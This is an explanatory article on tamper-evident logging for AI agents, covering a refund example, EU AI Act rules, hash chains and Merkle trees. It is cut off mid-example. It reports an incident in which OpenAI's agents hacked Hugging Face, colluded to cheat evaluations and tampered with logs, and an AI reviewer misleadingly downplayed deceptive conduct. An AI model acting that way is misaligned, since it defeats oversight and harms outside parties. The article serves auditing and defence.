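# Verifiable Records of AI System Actions: Tamper-Evident Logs, Outside Witnesses, and Whether a System May Act Without Proof

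## What an AI system's record is and how it can fail

An AI agent is a program that acts through other software, for example by sending emails, editing files, querying databases or paying out money. A language model usually chooses its steps. An agent's record, also called its log, is the stored account of its instructions, decisions and actions. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, normally keeps this record and so holds the main evidence about its own conduct. A verifiable record is one that outsiders can check without taking the operator's word.

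Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the starting dates as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given dispute.

### How an agent acts, and what writes it down

The language model inside an agent only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent turns that text into action. The surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. One user request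 can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Other software may sit between the harness and the tool. Some operators add a service that checks each call against the organisation's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a human first". Anthropic's hosted agents reach some outside tools through a proxy, which fetches the passwords and access tokens so that the harness never handles them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also describes a log stored apart from the harness so that it survives a harness crash, but the harness still writes the events into it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote to the log in every one.

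"The operator" can also be several organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build the logging and deployers to protect it from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordination layer has to keep their audit trails coherent.

### The 450-dollar refund

Take a case adapted from Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*. A shop's support agent refunds a customer 450 dollars, and some weeks later someone asks on whose authority. The situation is an ordinary one: Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the payment company's guide to connecting agents to its services, lists "Create refund" among the things an agent can call, and marks it for human confirmation. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above 200 dollars. A reasonable entry, with invented details, might be:

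```
operation:  rf-0091
time:       2026-11-12 10:04:31 UTC
agent:      support-agent 3.2, on ticket 5518
tool:       create_refund
arguments:  charge ch-204, 450.00 USD
rule:       refunds-v7 (over 200 USD: manager approves)
approval:   ap-77, manager Ortiz
result:     refund issued
```

A single missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log holds (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, *Auditable Agents*, 2026). The paper gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits its arguments, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Without the approval line, nobody could tell from this entry whether the shop kept its own rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also storing how many times the agent has used each approval. That seems worth having, since an agent that used ap-77 for two refunds would otherwise leave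 two entries that each look in order.

The payment company will have its own record of the refund, but that record probably won't include Ortiz. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar gap. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may each have an accurate record, but none of these records links the charge to the task the user set.

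Different people need different things from the refund entry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes four groups of readers. Users need the consequential steps, developers need errors and detailed traces, and auditors need the versions of rules and software. Affected people should see only the action that concerns them, its claimed basis and how to seek a remedy. The shop's engineer wants to know why the agent chose a refund, and its auditor wants to know which version of the rule applied and whether Ortiz approved.

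Outsiders may have to read such records under conditions the operator sets. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI redacted parts of their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), before it was published. Courts may be the next outsiders to read such records, because California is suing OpenAI over the attack, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

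### Six ways the record can fail

The simplest failure is that someone alters an entry after the harness has written it, for example by changing 450 to 45 or replacing Ortiz with another name. This is often easy. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a plain text log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, whereas operating systems have long had ways to make a log append-only.

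A log can also lose its most recent entries. In Shaw's version of the refund story, the database crashes just after the money goes out and loses its last few seconds of writes. The remaining entries are still in order. Even a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, still passes its check because every surviving link is intact. A dishonest administrator could get the same result by deleting the latest entries.

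Sometimes an action is never logged. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that in July 2025 a researcher noticed Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opening a file and returning its contents without leaving a trace in the audit log. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1218*. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to the settings of Copilot Studio agents produced no log events, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Entries can also be missing without a security flaw. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one vendor's model, and each of those records appeared complete.

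An entry can be false from the moment it is written. For example, the harness might write "approval: ap-77, manager Ortiz" when nobody asked Ortiz. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by another coding harness, aider, and then making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Zhao constructs a less blatant teaching case, in which an agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no grant for it. The entry may be accurate about the click, but the email still went out without authority. A click under Ortiz's account could mislead the shop's auditor in the same way.

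Backdating misstates the order of events. Suppose the refund goes out on Thursday and Ortiz approves it on Friday, but the approval is dated Wednesday. The timestamp comes from the operator's own clock, so *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats it as a local assertion. If an independent service receives a fingerprint of the entry, it can confirm that the entry existed by then, but not when it was made.

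Finally, the operator can keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, which specialists call a split view. For example, the auditor receives a log in which Ortiz approved the refund, while the customer's lawyer receives one in which the agent acted on a standing rule. Each copy can be internally consistent, in which case neither reader will find anything wrong until they compare copies.

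### Integrity, completeness, truth and time

These failures damage four different properties, and a mechanism that protects one may not protect the others. Integrity means that entries have not changed since they were written, and alteration breaks it. Completeness means that the record contains everything it should, and a lost end or an unwritten entry breaks it. Truth means that an entry matches what happened. Time means that events happened and entries were written at the times given in the record. A split view is hard to classify because at least one of the copies must be altered, incomplete or false, but a reader with only one copy cannot tell which.

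Auditors of company accounts already draw part of this distinction. The auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao cites, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record has every event). Designers of agent logs do not always promise both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), quoted by Shaw, describes a design that guarantees the integrity of recorded events but "not that all events reach the recorder".

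Completeness is the odd one out, because nobody can measure it from the record alone. Brömme expresses coverage of the events that a policy requires as a ratio:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those that have a validated record. If the payment company lists 40 refunds for November and the shop's log has validated entries for 39 of them, C is 0.975. N has to come from a source other than the log. If the shop counted its own entries to get N, N would be 39 and C would be 1 despite the missing refund. Even a correctly measured C of 1 covers only the events that someone thought to expect.

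### Who might want the record to be wrong

Some of these failures are accidental, caused by crashes or bugs. When an adversary is involved, the adversary's identity matters a great deal.

An outsider might break into the shop's systems, or hide instructions in a complaint for the agent to follow, and then try to erase the traces. The agent itself might also tamper with the record. Greenblatt (2026), in a post announcing the METR and Redwood report, writes that OpenAI's agents tried to trick the program scoring their work, "including trying to tamper with logs". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

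A faulty or compromised harness is worse for the reader than a misbehaving agent, because the harness writes the entries and any seal it adds will be applied to its mistakes too. A dishonest operator is worse still, because it usually controls the database, the clock and the keys, and could cause all six failures. Shaw's study assumes an honest operator, but reports that at times several hundred of the newest entries were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint, and a malicious administrator could have deleted them.

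### Hashes and signatures

Most defences rest on two pieces of cryptography. The first, a hash function, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. An auditor who noted the hash of the refund entry in November can recompute it in February, and if the amount has changed, the hash will be different. A stray space would also change the hash, so systems first put each entry into a fixed format. But the operator can edit the entry and replace the stored hash with a new one that matches. Only someone who kept the old hash can then detect the edit.

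A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to sign and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. RSA, one of the older schemes, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the refund entry is 4. Ortiz computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and get the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If someone has since changed the entry so that its hash is 5, the check fails because it still gives 4. With numbers this small anyone could work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

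A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this entry. Brömme stresses that it does not establish that the signer was honest or what the signer intended. Its value as evidence also depends on who holds the key. The shop cannot forge the approval if only Ortiz has the key, but a harness that contains the key can sign false entries as well as true ones.

### What would be good enough

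People who build and audit these systems disagree about how much of this a record must withstand. There are four main views:

- The operator's own log, with ordinary access controls around it, is enough.
- The log must be tamper-evident, so that any later change to an entry shows.
- Outsiders must hold the log's fingerprint, because an operator that controls everything could rebuild the whole log.
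- A second party must write its own record of the same events, because no protection of a log makes a false entry true.

Some designers also require that no action run until its record is safely stored. Agents read records as well as write them, which raises the question of whether an agent may act on a record it cannot prove is genuine. For example, before issuing the refund, the shop's agent might look up approval ap-77 or find a stored note saying that Ortiz always approves refunds for this customer.

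## The view that the operator's own log is enough

Most companies that run agents keep ordinary logs protected by access controls, and some people consider this enough. Few argue for this view explicitly. It appears mostly in design choices about what an agent should do if logging fails, and engineers who let it continue have good reasons.

### The case for an ordinary log

Most of the time, the person reading a log works for the company that wrote it. If a shop's AI support agent refunds the wrong order, an engineer looks up the tool call, sees that the agent misread a ticket number, and fixes the fault. Nobody at the shop gains by deceiving the engineer, so a signature on the entry would add nothing. The same is true of many internal investigations, where people want to know what went wrong and don't suspect anyone of lying.

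Ordinary logs are also simple to keep, because the operator needs no signing keys, outside service or agreement with a third party about who may see what. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and products reach language models, a shared entry point that checks and forwards each request. The gateway's lasting record of a request is one line of text in a log that its proxy software writes for every connection anyway.

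Privacy is another reason for operators to keep their own logs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents that by default stores the messages sent to the model and the model's replies. The recorder removes the secrets it recognises, but it misses passwords, several kinds of key and most personal data, so the paper tells operators to treat it as a system that stores prompts. A shop that sent such a log to an outside keeper would also be sending its customers' complaints and addresses. It could send only a hash of each entry, but *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that registering even a hash with an outside log reveals that an interaction took place, and when.

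Engineers seem most persuaded by the argument that a logger should never stop useful work. PayPal's gateway carries more than 2,000 customer-support voice calls at once, some lasting half an hour. If it refused traffic whenever its metrics service was down, a record-keeping fault would cut off all those callers. A recorder can also do harm while it is running. Earlier versions of NovaFabric read an entire streamed reply to measure its size, so the agent received nothing until the reply had finished. Any component between an agent and its work can cause such problems, and a recorder that the agent has to wait for can cause more of them.

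### Engineers who let the work continue

Engineers call a system fail-open if it lets work continue when a control or a recorder is unavailable, and fail-closed if it stops the work. PayPal's gateway fails closed when the service that checks permissions is down, refusing requests so that the rules still hold during an outage. Sasidharan and colleagues write that "observability fails open", meaning that the gateway lets requests through when the metrics service is down.

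PayPal's engineers are stricter about changes to policies. When an administrator changes a policy, the gateway writes the audit entry in the same database transaction, so neither can be saved without the other. Policy changes are rare and a single one can affect thousands of people, whereas model requests run to millions a day. The engineers accept some risk of losing a record of a request but almost none of losing a record of a policy change, which suggests that they decide whether to "fail open" based on the particular event more than on a general philosophy.

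NovaFabric applies the rule more widely. "Capture never blocks the workload", writes Seyedkazemi Ardebili, and Shaw sums up the policy as capture that "must never stall or fail the agent". If the recorder hits an error, it logs the error and lets the agent's call proceed. When its fixed-size queues overflow, it drops events and logs the loss in a health file stored with the rest of the record. An auditor can then see that events are missing, but not what they were. Operators can turn on an optional strict mode to refuse the call instead.

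Many organisations use a program called Open Policy Agent (OPA) to evaluate rules like the shop's 200-dollar limit. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, the program uploads its decisions to a server in batches to save memory and network traffic. If the server returns an error, OPA keeps the batch and tries again after increasingly long waits. Shaw adds that the waiting decisions are held in memory, and that OPA discards the oldest ones when the buffer is full. Operators can also cap the number of decisions OPA buffers per second, and OPA drops any above that cap.

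Some omissions are deliberate. An operator can tell OPA to remove sensitive fields, such as passwords, before uploading a decision, and the uploaded event lists the removed fields. An operator can also write a rule that drops whole classes of decisions. An operator short of storage might log only refusals, which is reasonable for debugging, but Ortiz's approved refund would then be missing from the decision log.

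In *Enforcement Points for Agents*, a November 2026 draft that Shaw summarises, C. P. Liu and Y. Ni argue that hooks should generally fail open if they only observe an agent's calls and cannot allow or refuse them. This is understandable, because a hook that stops the agent whenever the hook crashes is acting as a badly designed control when it was never meant to block anything.

None of these engineers claims that an ordinary log would convince an opponent in a dispute. NovaFabric can sign and timestamp its records if operators switch this on, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence". They all believe that the work should take priority over recording when the two conflict. Someone could believe this and still want an outside party to keep the log's fingerprint.

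### The records PayPal lost

PayPal's experience shows that failing open can lose records. At first the gateway put each usage event into a queue in memory and sent it on later. Sasidharan and colleagues write, "That design lost data silently". Events disappeared when the queue was full, when repeated attempts to send them failed, when a server was shutting down, and when a client disconnected before the reply ended.

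These losses were concentrated in busy periods, shutdowns and interrupted requests, which are also the times when something is most likely to have gone wrong. A log that is 99% complete on an average day could be much less complete for the one hour an investigator cares about.

The team moved the record to the proxy's own access log. The proxy writes a line for every connection, including those that the client breaks off and those that arrive while the permission service is down. The line goes to disk on the same machine, and a separate program ships it to the company's data warehouse. Entries can still be lost, but now only a few seconds' worth if the proxy crashes and a few seconds more if the whole machine fails. One PayPal workload has peaked at 60,000 requests a minute, so five seconds of that traffic would be 5,000 requests, probably spread over several machines. The team ran the old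 and new systems side by side for a while to compare their records.

A second silent fault was a missing setting in the proxy's configuration. The proxy discards information that the permission service attaches to a request, such as the user's name and the cost, unless its configuration explicitly accepts it. The log therefore had a line for every request, but those columns were empty. Only a test of the complete system, with a real proxy, exposed the mistake.

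The repaired log is still PayPal's own, and it still doesn't delay traffic. The episode partly supports the view, because it shows that careful engineering can bring an operator's log close to complete when the threat is accidents. That engineering doesn't protect the log from an employee with write access to the warehouse. The log also contains less than a record of an agent's actions would need. Each row gives the caller, the model, the amount of text processed and the cost, but not what an agent did with the reply. The team is working on extending the gateway to tool calls and autonomous agents.

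### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires roughly the kind of log that this view considers enough. Under Article 12(1), high-risk systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime, and those events should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Article 19(1) requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their name on them, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls.

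These obligations do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group, in which case the Act's logging articles would not apply to it.

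None of the three articles requires a company to make its log tamper-evident or to give a copy or a fingerprint of it to anyone else. Elsewhere in the Act, Article 21 lets a national authority ask a provider for its logs, but the authority receives whatever the provider has kept. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they behave, which does not cover an operator editing its own database.

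Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. Suppose an employer's screening agent rejects a job applicant on 10 January 2028. If six months suits the system's purpose and no other law requires longer, the employer may delete the log on 10 July. If the applicant first hears in the autumn that others were treated differently, the employer may already have legally deleted the evidence.

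EU rules for the financial sector are stricter. The Digital Operational Resilience Act governs how banks, insurers and payment firms manage their computer systems, and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 supplies the details. Article 12 of that regulation requires firms to protect logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. Firms must also synchronise their clocks with a documented, reliable source and have ways to detect logging failures like PayPal's silent queue. The AI Act accommodates these rules by requiring financial institutions to keep their AI logs as part of the documentation they already keep under financial law.

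Even so, protecting a log against tampering is a weaker requirement than making it tamper-evident. A bank could meet the weaker requirement with strict access rules and backups, and an outsider still couldn't check whether someone with the right password had changed an entry. The financial rules don't require an outside copy either. A firm can apparently satisfy both sets of rules and remain the only keeper of its own record.

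### Standards in preparation

Technical standards may eventually require more. The international project on logging by AI systems is ISO/IEC 24970, and the European one is prEN 18229-1, a draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Zhao, who reviewed drafts current in September 2026, finds that such documents, like Article 12, do not specify which records would settle a given claim.

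At least one draft does require tamper evidence. The draft, known as AIMS, is about authenticating and authorising agents and comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", which binds only those who choose to implement the draft. AIMS also lists seven fields that every audit record needs, including the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record of the 450-dollar refund could therefore be tamper-evident, contain all seven fields and omit the amount.

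A separate IETF effort, AUDIT, deals directly with agent records. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session to discuss forming a working group. In the proposal, last updated on 28 May 2026, Kühlewind argues that existing logs and permission systems each capture one part of what an agent does, and that nothing links a user's intent to the resulting action across different companies. Shaw wrote at the end of November that AUDIT was not yet a working group. Its documents are still individual drafts, and they conflict. Liu and Ni propose that observing hooks fail open, while another draft requires a record before any high-risk action.

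The architecture draft, dated 7 September 2026, goes against the view that one operator's log is enough. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records itself "can produce useful telemetry" but cannot by itself give a third party proof that its operator cannot deny. They therefore want the store of records to be separate from the agent. They would also have the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction, with a shared identifier linking the parts.

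But the draft lets designers choose whether to add signed statements about where a record came from, registration in an append-only public log, both, or neither. A later passage says that consequential records are attested and registered, which is hard to reconcile with allowing neither. The draft also allows each agent's operator to run the store for its own agent, and acknowledges that this requires more trust in the operator. Its purpose is to let an auditor prove afterwards what happened. Using records to control an agent in real time is out of scope, so the draft does not support the idea that an agent should wait for its log before acting.

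The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The companion report on agents recommends that logs include the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its choices, which is much more than the refund entry contains. The report also recommends giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.

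According to the same companion report, regulators are converging on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident and thorough audit trails. That conclusion looks premature, because the official texts it quotes in support call for automatic recording, operational logs and records that allow inquiry. Tamper evidence appears instead in the report's advice to deployers and its industry examples, such as a proposal from IBM and a service from Alibaba Cloud. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not as policy, so it doesn't oblige anyone to build such a log.

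### Investigating OpenAI from OpenAI's records

The METR and Redwood investigation of OpenAI's agents is a good test of what outsiders can learn from an operator's own records. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. From this material they worked out how about 1,200 agents had cooperated over several days, and they published 91 pages on it. The records were much less useful during the event. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

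OpenAI also decided what the investigators could look at. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the web version from Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the period before the attack and the days after it, for which outsiders have mainly the company's account.

The investigators were open about gaps, and readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quote several of the relevant passages. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to review more data and run more experiments because of "dataset limitations in earlier versions of this report". The team could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers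 had no access either. In the same discussion, one of the authors adds that they did not look into what happened at the end of the agents' runs. Greenblatt and the other investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

The three investigators also had more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to go through the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense. One reader points out that the model they used most had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators called its analysis substantially misleading, but they had no specific evidence that it had done this on purpose.

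One reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. That reader wanted a neutral body with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. Another thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's version. Both have a point, but neither mentions that while the return visits fixed the gaps the investigators had noticed, a transcript missing from every batch would have been hard to notice.

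Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI dishonestly altered or withheld transcripts, but the agents did try to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. If that figure is right, around 90 of the 1,300 transcripts were unreliable before any investigator opened them, and rules that kept outsiders away from the log would not have prevented it.

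## The view that a log must show tampering: hash chains and Merkle trees

Access controls reduce the number of people who could change the 450-dollar refund to 45 dollars without being noticed, but someone still needs enough access to repair the database. People who hold the second view therefore want the log's structure to expose edits, so that readers don't have to trust everyone who had that access.

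A tamper-evident log also helps honest operators, because an operator accused of editing an ordinary log has no way to show that it didn't. *Agent Flight Recorder* argues that the tracing tools agent developers use today help a cooperative operator find faults but rely on logs that their owner can change. The tamper-evident recorder it describes adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

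### Linking the entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it. In a slightly simplified form, Shaw gives the rule as:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

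SHA-256 takes too long to work by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that writes the previous hash and the new entry side by side, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the refund agent's log has four entries, for refunds of 120, 450, 35 and 75 dollars, and the starting value h_0 is 00. The first hash is 23, the remainder when 00120 is divided by 97. The second is 73, the remainder when 23450 is divided by 97. The last two columns show the same calculation after someone changes 450 to 45.

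| Entry | Refund | Joined number | Hash | Joined number after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 00120 | 23 | 00120 | 23 |
| 2 | 450 | 23450 | 73 | 23045 | 56 |
| 3 | 35 | 73035 | 91 | 56035 | 66 |
| 4 | 75 | 91075 | 89 | 66075 | 18 |

If the editor changes only the amount, a reader who recomputes the second hash gets 56 but finds 73 in the log. If the editor also replaces 73 with 56, the mismatch moves to entry 3. The first hash is still right, but every hash from the second onwards is wrong. The same check catches an entry missing from the middle of the log, or two entries in the wrong order. (Unlike SHA-256, the toy function is easy to fool, since a refund of 353 dollars in second place also gives 73.)

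But someone who can write to the whole log can go on to replace 91 with 66 and 89 with 18, which makes every link correct again. The calculation uses no secret, and a laptop could redo a million entries in seconds. Only a person who kept the old final hash, 89, would notice the change.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the DNA that AI agents design, acknowledges that its hash chain reveals accidental changes and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by the administrator who controls both the log and the program that checks it. The system can mix a secret key into every hash, which stops an editor who lacks the key, but an administrator will often have it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, reports the same limit for a gateway that approves agents' tool calls, where a rewrite of the whole database can be detected only if someone outside holds the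 newest hash.

Removing entries from the end is even easier because it requires no recomputation. If someone deletes the last seven of 100 entries, entries 1 to 93 still match their hashes and have no gaps in their sequence numbers. A crash can cause the same loss by accident, as in the refund story. In an experiment, Shaw configured a database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes destroyed seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still verified. A reader who had the newest hash or the number of entries from another source would have caught the loss, and BioFirewall's checker accepts both.

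### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, asked how much of a log could survive a break-in on the machine that keeps it. Their logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each new entry, it then does three things:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag on the newest hash. The tag is a message authentication code, a kind of keyed hash that only someone with the key can make or check.
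3. It hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101, but hashing cannot be reversed, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge tags for the first 100 entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can derive all the others from it.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a break-in, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. They also said that if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, it should send each entry there immediately. The scheme also relies on the logging machine erasing its keys. That assumption is reasonable for an operator worried about intruders, but an operator who meant to cheat could copy the starting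 key on the first day and rewrite the whole log later.

Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found another gap, which they call a truncation attack. An intruder will most want to remove the newest entries, because they show the break-in. Deleting the last seven of 100 entries leaves 93 with correct tags, and the trusted machine cannot detect the loss unless it has an expected count. It usually doesn't have one, because most logs grow irregularly. The attack works only while the log is open, because an intruder cannot forge an earlier ending once the logging machine has written a closing entry and erased its last key.

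They also found a way to deceive a reader who checks only the newest tag. The intruder edits entry 80, recomputes the chain from there and leaves the old tags unchanged, then uses the stolen key to write entry 101 with a correct tag. Tags 80 to 100 no longer match the chain, but the reader doesn't check them. Schneier and Kelsey had treated one correct tag as proof that every earlier entry was intact.

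Ma and Tsudik replace the separate tags with a single running tag. The machine combines each new tag with the running one and then erases the new tag. To pass off a log of 93 entries, the intruder would need the running tag as it stood at entry 93, which the machine no longer has. An old backup might still contain it, and restoring that backup would give a shorter log that still verifies.

Later schemes of this sort have had mixed success. Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke three of them, including two that use a running tag, although all three had security proofs. That seems a good reason to use simpler constructions where they suffice.

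### Building a Merkle tree

A hash chain is also slow to check. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the shop would have to supply data for every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter.

The builder first hashes each entry separately, and these hashes form the leaves of the tree. The builder then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, does the same with the results, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. With the toy function and the shop's four refunds, the tree looks like this:

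```
root                 88
                   /    \
pairs           34        83
               /  \      /  \
leaves       23    62  35    75
              |     |   |     |
refunds     120   450  35    75
```

The second refund is 450, and its leaf is 62, the remainder when 450 is divided by 97. Joining leaves 23 and 62 gives 2362, with remainder 34. Joining 35 and 75 gives 3575, with remainder 83. Joining 34 and 83 gives 3483, with remainder 88, which is the root. If someone changes the second refund to 45, its leaf becomes 45, the value above it becomes 17, and the root becomes 37.

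An inclusion proof shows that an entry sits under a particular root. Suppose an auditor has kept the root 88, and the shop produces entry 3, the 35-dollar refund, along with two hashes: 75, the leaf next to it, and 34, the hash of the other pair. The auditor hashes the entry to get 35, joins it to 75 to get 83, and joins 34 to that to get 88. This matches the root, so the entry was in the log when someone computed the root. If the shop had shown a refund of 36 dollars, the auditor would have got 91. The shop didn't have to show any other entries.

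Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes about 640 bytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log begins with everything in the older one. Suppose the agent issues four more refunds, of 60, 220, 15 and 95 dollars. The top hash of these four is 79. Joining the old root, 88, to 79 gives 8879, which leaves a remainder of 52, the new root. An auditor who kept 88 and now receives 52 needs only 79 to check that the first four entries are unchanged.

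If the shop had changed 450 to 45 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have the hash 37 and the new root would be 93. To satisfy the auditor, the shop would need a number that, when joined to 88, hashes to 93. Anyone could find one by trial and error with the toy function, but nobody knows how to find one with SHA-256.

The proof is this short because four and eight are both powers of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which going from three entries to seven takes four hashes. They show that a proof never needs more hashes than the number of levels plus one, which is 21 for a million entries. Their standard also puts one byte in front of each entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

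When the number of entries is not a power of two, Agent Flight Recorder's program repeats the last leaf. A log of three entries then has the same root as a log of four in which the last entry appears twice. The entries have sequence numbers, so a careful checker would notice the repeat, but could not detect it from the root alone.

People had long used Merkle trees to protect fixed data. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) worked out how to compare successive versions of a growing Merkle tree, which they called a history tree. They estimated that proving one event's presence in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their prototype took 3 kilobytes. They also showed how a log's keeper could delete expired events and prove that it had removed nothing else, which would suit an operator with a six-month retention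 rule.

Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same one. It is the basis of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Their RFC 9162 replaced RFC 6962, which is still the usual model for agent logs. Shaw's system keeps a hash chain and periodically seals signed Merkle checkpoints over ranges of it in the same style. *Right to History* (2026) applies the design to the actions of agents on a computer.

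Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering with a log will never be detected if nobody examines it. A dishonest keeper who knows that nobody will check a new entry can alter it freely. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the programs that submit events pass each new root to auditors immediately. The next section discusses who those auditors might be.

### One form for every entry

Two honest people can hash the same refund and get different results. In JSON, a text format common in logs, these two lines have the same meaning:

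```
{"tool": "create_refund", "amount": 450.00}
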